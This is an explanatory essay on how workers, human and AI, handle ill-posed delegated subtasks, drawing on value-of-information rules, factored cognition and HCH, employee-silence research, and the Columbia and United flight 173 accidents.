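# Pushback, clarifying questions and escalation by workers handed ill-posed subtasks

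## What is an ill-posed subtask, and what can the worker who receives one do?

Delegation means splitting a large task into subtasks and handing them to other people or, increasingly, to AI models. The worker is the person or model that receives a subtask, and the caller is the one that set it and will use the result. Some subtasks are ill-posed, meaning that they leave out something the worker needs, contain conflicting requirements, assume something false, or make sense by themselves but don't serve their purpose. Employees who get such an assignment can ask what it is for, object to it, or take it to a manager. An AI model that answers one small question inside a larger system may not be able to do any of these.

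### One tree, four defects

Suppose a city council wants to know whether to electrify its bus fleet next year. A coordinator splits this root question into subquestions and gives each to a different worker, who sees that subquestion and nothing else. Workers may split theirs again, and answers go back up to whoever posed the question. The result is a decomposition tree:

- Should the city electrify its bus fleet next year?
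  - Depot: Can the depot handle the new buses?
  - Routes: How can all 80 buses charge at the depot from midnight to 5 a.m. while 12 of them keep running the night routes?
  - Cost: How much of the purchase price will the state's electric-bus grant cover?
  - Cost: What is the lowest list price of a twelve-metre electric bus?

The depot question is missing information. "Handle" could refer to the power supply, the parking bays or the mechanics' skills, and the worker does not know how many buses are coming. The routes question has contradictory requirements, since a bus cannot be on the road and at the charger at the same time. Both requirements are in one sentence, so a careful reader will notice the conflict. If the coordinator had given the charging hours to one worker and the night timetable to another, neither would have seen it.

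The grant question rests on a false premise, because the state closed the grant to new applicants last spring. The wording doesn't reveal this, so the worker has to know it or look it up. The list-price question is clear and answerable, but it is irrelevant because the maker of the cheapest bus has a two-year waiting list and the council is deciding about next year. To notice that, the worker would need to know about the waiting list and that the root question specified "next year", but the worker never saw the root question.

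*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes another list of defects, from a benchmark called Noisy-ToolBench. The benchmark's makers introduce four kinds of defect into requests to AI agents: missing information, ambiguous references, factual errors and demands that the available tools cannot meet. The list omits irrelevance, perhaps because a standalone request isn't part of a larger plan that it could fail to serve.

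### What the worker can do about it

A worker who suspects a defect has roughly eight options. They differ most in how much the caller finds out.

| Response | In the bus-fleet tree | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask (a clarifying question) | "Do you mean the power supply or the parking bays?" | Which piece is missing, before any work happens |
| Object (pushback) | "The grant closed last spring. Drop this question." | That the subtask is wrong, and why |
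| Escalate | The worker takes the charging conflict to the head of transport | Perhaps nothing at first; someone with more authority or context learns of the problem |
| Stop | The worker returns no charging plan | That there is no answer, though the reason stays open unless the worker gives it |
| Rewrite the task | The worker prices only buses that can arrive within a year | The answer to a better question, provided the worker mentions the change |
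| State an assumption and proceed | "Taking 'handle' to mean power: yes, for up to 40 buses." | An answer and the condition it depends on |
| Guess silently | "Yes." (The worker checked only the power supply.) | An answer, with no hint that other readings existed |
| Answer literally | "The lowest list price is $390,000." | A correct fact, with no hint that it does not matter |

To the caller, a silent guess, a literal answer, and an answer to a question the worker has quietly rewritten all look like a sound answer to a sound question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" in a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick one interpretation without mentioning the ambiguity, so the user gets a plausible number and has no reason to doubt it.

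### A question has a distribution of readings

Almost every question is a little ambiguous, so a worker needs some way to tell harmless ambiguity from the serious kind. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) treats a question as having a range of possible readings, some more likely than others. In its opening example, a Reddit user asks whether chiropractors are considered doctors. The answerer explains training and titles, but the asker wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicine. The paper defines a question as poorly posed when an answerer has thought about what the asker probably wants and still cannot pick out a dominant reading.

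They also measured this. For each of 500 Reddit questions, language models listed the possible readings, and another model checked which of them each reply had addressed. Replies with more upvotes counted for more. This gives every reading *i* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the entropy of the distribution,

H = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log₂ *p<sub>i</sub>*,

is low when most answerers settle on one reading and high when they scatter. Take the depot question. If 90% of workers would read it as being about power, 5% about bays and 5% about mechanics, the entropy is 0.57 bits. If they would split 40, 35 and 25, it is 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three readings. The words on the page are the same in both cases. What differs is how much the workers already know about the depot and the project.

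Entropy is a good measure of missing information but a poor measure of the other defects. Everyone would read the grant question the same way, so its entropy is near zero and the false premise goes undetected. The list-price question would also pass. Srikanth and colleagues count false presuppositions among the possible defects in a question, but their score detects them only when answerers respond to them in different ways.

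The most popular reading also may not be the asker's. Askers of high-entropy questions who replied to an answer based on a less popular reading were 11% more likely than askers of low-entropy questions to say the answer had met their need. Some of these answers told askers something they had not thought to ask about.

A single human reply covered 44% of the possible readings on average, while models covered 77%, even when told to keep to five sentences. People also often negotiated with the asker about what the question was. Covering every reading is a fair tactic for the depot question ("enough power, too few bays, mechanics untrained"), where the readings are few and each is quick to check, though the caller still has to pick the right one.

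### When asking is worth it

A question costs something too. It takes up the caller's time and holds up the work. The basic rule is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*<sub>question</sub> + *c*<sub>delay</sub>,

where *p* is the chance that the worker's best guess at the meaning is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and the right-hand side is the cost of the question plus the cost of waiting for the reply.

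Suppose the depot worker is about to order a survey, and surveying the wrong thing would waste $8,000. Asking first would cost $1,000: $100 for the coordinator's time and $900 for a one-day delay to the project. With the 90/5/5 split, the worker's best guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss from guessing is $800 and the worker should go ahead. With the 40/35/25 split, the chance is 60% and the expected loss is $4,800, so the worker should ask. The two options break even when the chance of a wrong guess is 12.5%.

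This version assumes that the reply clears everything up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form. Let *b* be the worker's belief about what the caller wants. *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action the worker could take right now, and *V*<sub>post</sub>(*b*, *q*) is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer to question *q*, averaged over the answers that might come back. The worker should ask only if

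*V*<sub>post</sub>(*b*, *q*) − *V*(*b*) − *c* > 0.

The simple rule follows if a right reading is worth *L* more than a wrong one and the answer removes all doubt. If the coordinator's reply is vague and only reduces the chance of error from 60% to 20%, the question is worth (0.6 − 0.2) × $8,000 = $3,200 instead of $4,800, so it is still worth asking. If no possible reply would change what the worker does next, the question is worth nothing, however unsure the worker feels.

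A rule for when to ask questions works better if it accounts for the stakes. Dong and colleagues had language models play a guessing game in which a right answer earned 1 point in the version about animals and 10 points in the version about medical diagnoses. A fixed policy such as "ask until you are 90% sure" applies the same threshold to both. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the best-tuned policy of that kind scored 11.49, while the value-of-information rule, which accounts for the stakes, scored 14.14.

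The arithmetic is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and lists interruption and latency as the drawbacks of asking. An early application in office software was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived two probability thresholds for it. Below the lower one the program did nothing, above the upper one it opened the calendar and filled in the appointment, and in between it asked. The thresholds vary with circumstances. For example, the upper one should be higher when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted calendar window is then more disruptive.

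The simple rule also ignores what happens after a wrong guess. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compare the value of asking with the value of acting, which includes what the assistant would learn from being corrected. When their simulated users could easily correct an answer, asking first often gained nothing. In the bus example, suppose the worker can sketch a draft before ordering any survey, the coordinator will read it the same afternoon, and redoing it costs $1,200. Even at a 60% chance of misreading, the expected loss is now only $720, so the worker should start without asking.

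That only works if the coordinator can tell from the draft which reading the worker chose. If the worker answers "Yes, there is power for 40 buses" instead of just "Yes", the coordinator can see the assumption and correct it. Stating an assumption is therefore much better than guessing silently, and it adds only a few words.

### Factored cognition, amplification and HCH

Decomposition trees matter in AI safety because of a problem with supervision. People can train a model on tasks they can do or judge themselves, but some tasks are too big for any one person to do or judge. One proposed solution, factored cognition, breaks hard thinking into small questions and has separate workers answer them, each with little context.

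Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method. One of their examples of a task beyond human scale is designing a transit system, which is close to the bus fleet example. A human expert *H* receives a question *Q* and comes up with a helpful subquestion *Q*₁, which a copy of the model *X* answers. After repeating this a set number of times, *H* uses the subanswers to answer *Q*. Together, *H* and the copies of *X* form a combined system, Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*). Training *X* to predict this system's answers makes *X* a better helper, which in turn improves the combined system. Amplification is the part of this loop where a system becomes more capable by consulting many copies of itself.

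The experiments by Christiano and colleagues provide little evidence about ill-posed subquestions. The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-coded program split them up in place of a human. A person splitting up the bus question will sometimes do it badly, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

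HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized version. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Every worker in this tree has the caller's values, knowledge and good sense. But a copy does not know the caller's situation or why the question came up. A Hugh who receives the list-price question is no better able than anyone else to see that the answer is useless.

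Such trees can also be enormous. One commenter on the post asked what Hugh could manage with ten levels and ten queries per person, a tree of about 1.1 billion workers. If one subquestion in a hundred were ill-posed, there would be about 11 million of them, far more than any person at the top could look at.

### An employee stays, a subcall ends

A subcall is one invocation of a worker on one subquestion inside a decomposition tree. In the plainest designs it is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory of earlier calls, so everything it needs has to be in the message it receives. Its return channel, the set of things it may send back, holds an answer and nothing else. (Richer channels are possible. Another commenter on the HCH post suggested that a copy of Hugh could report "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me.")

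Working products come fairly close to this. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for the coding tool Claude Code, describes helper models that the main model can launch for side tasks. Each helper normally starts with a fresh context, without the conversation that led to its task. The main model passes on only a delegation message that it writes, so Anthropic advises developers to include any file paths, error messages and decisions in it. Only the helper's final message returns to the main model. Helpers cannot use the tool for asking the user questions, and the main model cannot reopen two of the built-in types after they finish.

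The product is looser than the pure subcall in other ways. The main model can resume most helpers with their history intact, some helpers can message other agents, and a variant called a fork inherits the whole conversation. The pure subcall is therefore best seen as one end of a range. It is useful to study because the worker has only the wording of the task to work from.

An employee given the depot question, by contrast, was probably at last month's meeting and remembers that the worry was about power. If not, the employee can ask the coordinator down the hall, or go to the head of transport if the coordinator is wrong. An employee who guesses badly will still be there on Thursday when somebody notices, and will read the coordinator's next question with more suspicion. Horvitz's principles for software that shares work with people include a memory of recent interactions, which the employee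 already has.

Being available does not guarantee that any of this happens. In the Reddit data of Srikanth and colleagues, where anyone can reply to anyone, askers responded to only 7% of comments, and about a fifth of those responses made clear whether the answer had met the need. The human answerers could still have asked, but a plain subcall can only read its question, answer it and end. Its return channel holds only answers, so the inequality cannot change what it does. A subcall with a 60% chance of misreading the depot question answers it anyway, and the coordinator receives a "yes".

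## Why do employees stay silent about assignments they think are wrong?

An employee who thinks an assignment is wrong can usually tell somebody, but often doesn't. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave or try to change it from within, options that have been known as exit and voice since the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Loyalty makes them slower to leave. Many people stay and keep the problem to themselves, which management researchers call silence.

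Elizabeth Morrison's 2023 review, summarized in Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, covers 158 papers from 2014 to 2021. It defines voice as informal, optional communication to someone higher up that is meant to improve something. This excludes grumbling to colleagues and going to the press, but includes pushback against a boss who assigned the task and most escalation.

### How common is silence?

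For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. About half were generally comfortable speaking up in their current job, and just under a quarter were not comfortable at all.

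The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain things. Most of them said they could talk about a specific task or project, but not about wider problems in the organization. So the figure of 34 out of 40 probably overstates how often people keep quiet about a badly set task. In the study's closest categories, 14 people felt unable to raise problems with how the organization works, and 9 felt unable to voice disagreement with company decisions.

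Interviewees could give several reasons for their silence:

| Reason | People out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience, tenure or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Not wanting to hurt or embarrass someone | 8 |
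| An unsupportive or distant supervisor | 8 |

The order of the list means little, since one or two more interviews could have changed it. The interviewees were fairly young part-time MBA students at one university, and their memories of past events may have been incomplete or inaccurate. They may also have wanted to look good. Milliken and colleagues think this would have led them to underreport silence, because MBA students probably like to see themselves as people who speak up.

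Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the problem and were just as uneasy about raising it. This fits Morrison and Milliken's 2000 theory of organizational silence. Their popular account, *Sounds of Silence*, describes a company whose chief executive wears no clothes. Employees compliment the outfit in public and whisper about it in private. According to the theory, employees watch and talk to one another until they share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The theory predicts more silence in centralized organizations and in those where managers and junior staff differ demographically.

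### Fear and futility

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a weighing of expected costs and benefits. It can be written in the same form as the rule for asking questions. An employee speaks up if

*q* × *B* > *r* × *H* + *e*,

where *q* is the chance that somebody acts on the concern, *B* is how much the employee values the fix, *r* is the chance of being punished, *H* is the harm from punishment, and *e* is the effort of raising the matter. Fear is a high *r* × *H*. Futility is a low *q*.

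Suppose *B* is 100, *q* is 30%, *r* is 10%, *H* is 400 and *e* is 5. The expected benefit of speaking up is 30 and the expected downside is 45, so the employee stays silent. If the company guarantees confidentiality and *r* falls to zero, the downside drops to 5 and the employee speaks. But if the chance of action is only 2%, the expected benefit is 2, which is still less than 5, so the employee stays silent even with the guarantee. Similarly, an anonymous hotline removes the fear of speaking up, but reporting is still futile if nobody reads the reports.

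Employees who are afraid to speak up need protections, such as the ombudsman outside the chain of command that Milliken and colleagues suggest. If employees stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, the remedy is someone to tell who can act on the concern and who reports back on what happened. Some evidence suggests that futility is the more common problem. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, cites a 2022 study in which apathy appeared to be more widespread than fear.

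The two causes can also overlap, since a powerless employee is easy to punish and easy to ignore. Morrison, See and Pan found that people who feel powerless tend to keep quiet, based on a laboratory experiment and two surveys described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. The effect was much weaker when employees saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*.

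Employees also make this decision less calmly than the formula implies. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people recall information that matches their fear, and so may overestimate the danger.

### Rules that nobody tests

Employees sometimes stay silent without weighing whether to speak up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They conducted interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and then developed measures for five of them. These measures helped predict silence even after accounting for other known factors.

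The five beliefs, as listed by the blog From the pages, in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), are roughly these:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who hold such beliefs may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as saying that speaking up can simply seem "wrong or out of place". The beliefs are also hard to correct. An employee who criticizes a plan only when they have a solution never finds out that the boss would have welcomed the criticism alone. A new manager can inherit a silent team this way.

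### Psychological safety

Even within one company, some teams speak up much more than others. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tried to explain this difference through psychological safety, which she defined as a shared belief among a team's members that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. People on such a team don't expect to be embarrassed, rejected or punished for asking for help or admitting a mistake. Psychological safety is different from closeness, since close-knit groups can be bad at disagreeing.

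Edmondson studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. In total, 427 team members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also reported how often their team engaged in what she calls learning behavior, such as seeking feedback and looking for outside information. Managers who received each team's work separately rated the team's performance.

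Teams that felt safer reported more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80. That figure is probably inflated because the same people answered both sets of questions. When outside managers rated learning behavior instead, the correlation was 0.60.

Edmondson then tested whether safety improves performance through learning behavior, a relationship called mediation. Teams that scored one point higher on safety scored 0.67 points higher on performance. When she compared teams with the same level of learning behavior, the difference shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant, while learning behavior still predicted performance. These results would fit if safety helps only because it leads people to ask, check and correct. But Edmondson measured the teams without changing anything about them, so success may also have made teams feel safe.

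On one product development team where people did not feel safe speaking up, several members wanted to carry out an ill-posed assignment from management without questioning it because they were "worried about getting their hands slapped". One member thought the project served the company's internal needs and not its customers. The team pursued approaches that led nowhere, and a senior manager said that it learned too slowly.

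Later work broadly supports the link between psychological safety and good outcomes but makes it look weaker. State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* reports that a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues confirmed most of the expected associations, though many were only moderate. A 2025 review, summarized in Psych Safety's *Team Learning in the Field*, still treats safety as central to helping teams learn and lists cultural differences among the open questions. Morrison's review adds that safety is tied more closely to reporting problems than to making suggestions. That makes sense, because pointing out that a grant has closed implies that somebody made a mistake in a way that suggesting leasing as another option doesn't.

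### The Columbia imagery requests

The space shuttle Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing launch film saw that a large piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage, but the film did not show exactly where the foam had struck, and some parts of the wing were far more vulnerable than others. The team's software was little help, because engineers had validated it only for debris of up to 3 cubic inches and the foam measured roughly 1,200.

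Engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* reports three separate requests for images.

| Request | Who received it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| January 17: Bob Page, head of the group reviewing launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, who asked a Defense Department representative on January 22 to start planning | Linda Ham, chair of the Mission Management Team, ended the military's preparations that morning |
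| January 21: Bob White, a contractor manager whose employees were on the assessment team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, who called another Defense Department office and said he was only gathering information | It ended with the same cancellation |
| January 21: Rodney Rocha, the assessment team's co-chair, with the whole team's support | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack wrote back the next day that the project was not requesting outside images |

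NASA asked the military for images and withdrew the request within 90 minutes. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Ham had asked several managers whether there was a "requirement" for images, and none could name one. She never asked the assessment team, even though it was analyzing the strike.

The cancellation was partly a response to the call Hale had made, but Rocha's team took it as a final answer to its own request. A contractor manager also told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed images to establish how bad the damage was, but could not get them without establishing that first.

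Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day a Mission Control representative offered to pursue the request through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought managers were unlikely to change their minds without definitive data. Both reasons are among the five beliefs that Detert and Edmondson described, but Rocha had better grounds for them than most people, since managers had just turned down the request for images.

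On January 24 the team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, and stressed how uncertain the analysis was. The manager who took this to Ham's meeting mentioned the uncertainty briefly. Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and he said yes. The official minutes left out the debris strike. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

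Less alarming news spread more easily. An engineer at another NASA center simulated landings with two flat tires, one possible result of the damage. He sent the favorable results to a wide audience but shared the most unfavorable scenario only with his managers and a few engineers.

The engineers on the assessment team fell silent only after they had asked for pictures through several channels and been refused without explanation. A survey of the team on January 27 would have found that its members agreed the flight was safe and had stopped asking for pictures, although most still wanted them.

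NASA later defended the decision by saying the military would have helped if the request had been urgent. "We had no basis upon which to determine urgency," its witness said in testimony published by SpaceRef. The board recommended making images in orbit "a standard requirement" for every flight, as Route Fifty's *Crash probe panel urges in-flight shuttle imagery* (2003) reported, so that engineers would no longer have to prove they needed them.

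### When is a manager right to say no?

Many objections are mistaken, though the engineers' objections look obviously right in hindsight. Even good objections take time to hear, and a manager who stops a production line for every doubt will produce very little. Edmondson acknowledges that learning behavior takes time without guaranteed results and can make a team less efficient if its work is highly routine.

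Ham's side had an argument too. Debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, and until then the shuttle had always survived those strikes. Treating each one as an emergency would have raised more than a hundred false alarms. Ham also doubted that pictures would help. According to notes the board obtained, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it".

That is a sound argument if the premise is true. By the same value-of-information rule that applies to clarifying questions, the images were worth taking if

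*p*<sub>damage</sub> × *p*<sub>fix</sub> × *L* > *c*,

where *p*<sub>damage</sub> is the chance that the images would reveal serious damage, *p*<sub>fix</sub> is the chance that NASA could then save the crew, *L* is the loss of the crew and shuttle, and *c* is the cost of taking the pictures. If *p*<sub>fix</sub> is zero, the left-hand side is zero however bad the damage is.

Some evidence supported a low *p*<sub>fix</sub>. The assessment team found no alternative re-entry path that would substantially reduce heating around the impact area. But Rocha's request had listed other options to discuss, including changing the temperature of the shuttle's structure before re-entry and limiting its turns. During the investigation, the board's chairman said it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome, according to the aviation journalist Tim Furniss.

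The managers' position is weak because the board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the images would be or what they would cost. Ham worried that science experiments would have to stop while the shuttle turned to face the cameras. Suppose there was a 5% chance of serious damage and a 10% chance of fixing it. The pictures would then have had a 1 in 200 chance of saving seven people, which is easily worth some lost experiment time.

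The managers also had a stake in the answer. If foam strikes had counted as a safety problem, NASA's rules would have delayed the next flight, which Ham was due to help manage. She had privately called the existing justification for flying with foam loss "lousy". A manager has good reason to discount an objection when the work is routine, a mistake would have minor consequences, or no answer could change the plan. But the manager has to know that one of these conditions holds, and in Columbia's case nobody had checked.

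### Which causes of silence depend on having a career?

An employee who is leaving on Friday, needs no reference and will never see these colleagues again has no reason to fear being labeled a troublemaker, damaging a useful relationship or losing a promotion, which are three of the fears raised in the interviews. The employee may still not want to embarrass a colleague, and psychologists have found that people dislike delivering bad news even when it isn't their fault.

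Doubt about their own understanding can also keep employees silent. An employee who sees only one part of a project can't easily tell whether an assignment is pointless or has a purpose they can't see. Lack of experience, tenure or rank was the most common reason for silence in the interviews, but that category combines this kind of doubt with a lack of power, so we can't tell how many of the 13 people would have stayed silent even if speaking up carried no risk.

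Employees with no career left to protect may also stay silent because they believe nobody will act. Rocha gave up on the images partly because he expected another refusal, and he would have had the same reason to give up if he had been retiring the next day.

A stateless subcall is a more extreme case than the employee who leaves on Friday. It has no reputation to protect and no boss to meet again, so protection from retaliation would not make it more likely to object. But it sees only one question, so it has good reason to doubt its own understanding. And if it can return only answers, there really is no chance that anyone will act on its objection.

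## What happens when a subordinate sees that the captain or surgeon is wrong?

Columbia's engineers had to send requests through several managers, but a subordinate in a cockpit or an operating room is a few feet from the person making the mistake and may have only minutes to point it out. The main obstacle there is the authority gradient, the difference in status that makes a junior person reluctant to contradict a senior one. Airlines have tried to reduce its effects since about 1980, and hospitals later copied their methods.

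### United Airlines flight 173

On December 28, 1978, a DC-8 with 189 people on board was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a thump. The lights that should have shown the main wheels were locked did not come on. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. Then the plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

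The cockpit crew were the captain, a first officer (the second pilot) and a flight engineer, who monitored the plane's systems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, transcribed the cockpit recording in *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The transcript contains repeated talk about fuel. The plane burned about 220 pounds a minute while circling, so anyone in the cockpit could have worked out how long the fuel would last.

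| What the crew said about fuel | Minutes of fuel left | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|
| The first officer asked the captain what the gauge showed. It was 5,000 pounds. | 23 | Said that the blinking fuel pump lights were "about right" |
| The captain planned on another 15 minutes. "Not enough," said the flight engineer. It would "really run us low on fuel". | About 22 | Had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds |
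| The first officer asked again. The flight engineer said 4,000 pounds. | 18 | Sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin |
| The flight engineer said they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". | 14 | Said "Okay" and discussed what to do if the gear collapsed |
| The first officer said they were going to lose an engine. | Almost none for that engine | Asked "Why?" |

The captain planned to land at 6:05 p.m. with about 4,000 pounds of fuel. At 5:49 the plane had only 5,000 pounds, and it would burn about 3,500 in the next 16 minutes. Nobody on the recording said aloud that this would leave 1,500 pounds. By United's own estimate, the total fuel gauge could easily read 1,200 pounds too high.

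The flight engineer answered correctly but literally. He told the captain how much fuel there was, "four thousand", but the captain needed to know that it would last only 18 minutes. The NTSB noted that the flight engineer did not give the time remaining or say that they should hurry. It described the first officer's remarks as "subtle comments". After an engine failed, the first officer said directly for the first time that the plane should be on the ground.

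Although the accident became a standard example of deference to a captain, the investigators concluded only that the other two men had either not fully grasped how serious the fuel situation was or not managed to get their concern across. Their own lives were at risk, and the flight engineer died, so it is hard to believe that politeness would have kept them quiet if they had been sure the engines were about to stop. The investigators also found that apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel while the crew dealt with the landing gear.

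United already instructed crew members in its manual to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. The NTSB recommended that airlines also teach captains the merits of "participative management" and teach assertiveness to everyone else in the cockpit.

Before the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, a junior crew member raised a correct and timely concern. A KLM 747 began its takeoff in fog while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. KLM's flight engineer had heard a radio message suggesting this and asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, said emphatically that it was. The collision killed 583 people.

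### Mitigated speech

Linguists use the term "mitigation" for softening a request or warning. Joseph Goguen and Charlotte Linde studied it in NTSB transcripts and found, according to Krifka's summary, that first officers often soften what they say. They also found that softened suggestions were less likely to be taken up, and that crews softened their requests less once they recognized an emergency.

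Accident transcripts don't show how a captain would have phrased a first officer's warning, so Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave captains and first officers the same descriptions of in-flight incidents and asked what they would say to achieve a stated goal. Fischer's *Variation in Crew Communication* reports that, across 1,569 requests, captains used commands 36% of the time and first officers 10%, while first officers hinted more. When pilots described their own next action, captains simply announced it 91% of the time, while first officers sought the captain's agreement 57% of the time.

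Here is the fuel warning in each of the forms distinguished in the experiment, from a command to a hint. The last is what the flight engineer of flight 173 said.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn toward the airport now." |
| Obligation of the crew | "We need to be on the ground in ten minutes." |
| Suggestion to the crew | "Let's head in and finish the cabin on the way." |
| Query | "Do you want to start the approach?" |
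| Preference | "I'd rather start the approach soon." |
| Hint | "About three on the fuel and that's it." |

When a first officer only hints at a problem, the captain can naturally reply "Okay", and the first officer can't tell whether the captain has understood. A command avoids this because the captain has to obey it or refuse.

A subordinate can still have good reason to hint. The employee in the earlier example stayed silent because a 30% chance of a fix worth 100 did not make up for an expected downside of 45. Suppose a hint has a 20% chance of working, but its expected downside is 15 because the punishment is milder. The hint is then worth 20 − 15 = 5, so the employee hints.

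Avoiding a plane crash is worth far more, say 10,000. But if the first officer thinks there is only a 1% chance of a crash, the expected value of a fix is again 100 and hinting is still best. At a 10% chance, the expected value is 1,000 and plain speech is better, by 255 to 185. People who reason this way will hint while there is time to act and speak plainly once the danger is obvious, by which time it may be too late.

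### Plain warnings also fail

Speaking plainly doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analyzed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*. Before one crash caused by flying too low, the first officer hinted at the problem by complaining that the jumping altimeter "gives you a headache after a while", and the captain did not respond. On another flight, which crashed after stalling, the flight engineer told the captain to "keep your airspeed up", but the captain asked, "Where's the strobe?" while looking for a light near the runway.

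*Axing the totem pole*, from MDDUS, a British organization that defends doctors in legal cases, describes a medical student who told two surgeons she thought they were operating on the wrong side. They ignored her and removed the patient's healthy kidney.

In all but two of the 172 accidents, someone in the cockpit raised a hazard. Noort and colleagues take this as evidence that accidents don't generally come from silence, which is a useful correction to the common view. But they counted every mention of a hazard, however late or vague. Their example from flight 173 is the first officer saying "We can't make anything" when the engines were already failing. The captain at once told him to declare a mayday, and they coded the exchange as a concern that met with immediate action.

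The sample also contains only accidents. If a first officer says "we need to land now" and the captain lands, there is no crash and no published transcript. So the study can't measure how often speaking up works.

Crews responded worse to concerns from junior members than to those from captains, and repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns in 33 accidents. Crew members spoke up less on flights with poorer responses, although the responses explained only about 4% of the variation between flights. In another 82 accidents, the plane crashed even though every response was favorable. Sometimes the warning came too late. On one flight, the first officer pointed out a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but they had no time to avoid them.

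### Crew resource management

After flight 173, airlines developed training called crew resource management, or CRM. It teaches captains to ask the crew for information and any doubts, and to divide tasks in an emergency so that one person watches the fuel while another deals with the landing gear. It teaches other crew members to state a concern clearly and keep raising it. Crews usually practice in simulators. Hospitals have adapted the approach for surgical and emergency teams.

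A common tool is a graded script, which tells junior people how to raise a concern and when to become more forceful. One used in aviation is PACE, which stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. On flight 173, the flight engineer could have started by asking, "How much fuel do you want to land with?" If that didn't work, he could have said, "We have 18 minutes of fuel." He could then have said, "Holding for another 15 minutes is not safe", and finally, "Captain, you must turn toward the airport now."

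Hospitals often teach a shorter version called CUS, in which a nurse says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "This is a safety issue." Many also teach a two-challenge rule. Staff who get no adequate response to a concern should repeat it, and if that fails, take stronger action or go to someone else. This turns pushback into escalation. (Some workers also have a formal right to stop the job.)

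Scripts help with both problems in the hinting example. A senior doctor who knows the script will recognize "I am uncomfortable" as a step in it and is less likely to take it as an insult, so the speaker can expect less punishment. The fixed wording also makes the concern harder to miss. If nothing happens, the next step in the script is to be more direct, which prevents the warning from ending with the first "Okay".

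Some experimental evidence suggests that this sort of practice helps, at least in simulations. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, compared trainee anesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision with others who had received only general teamwork training. Those with the specific training performed better in a simulated emergency.

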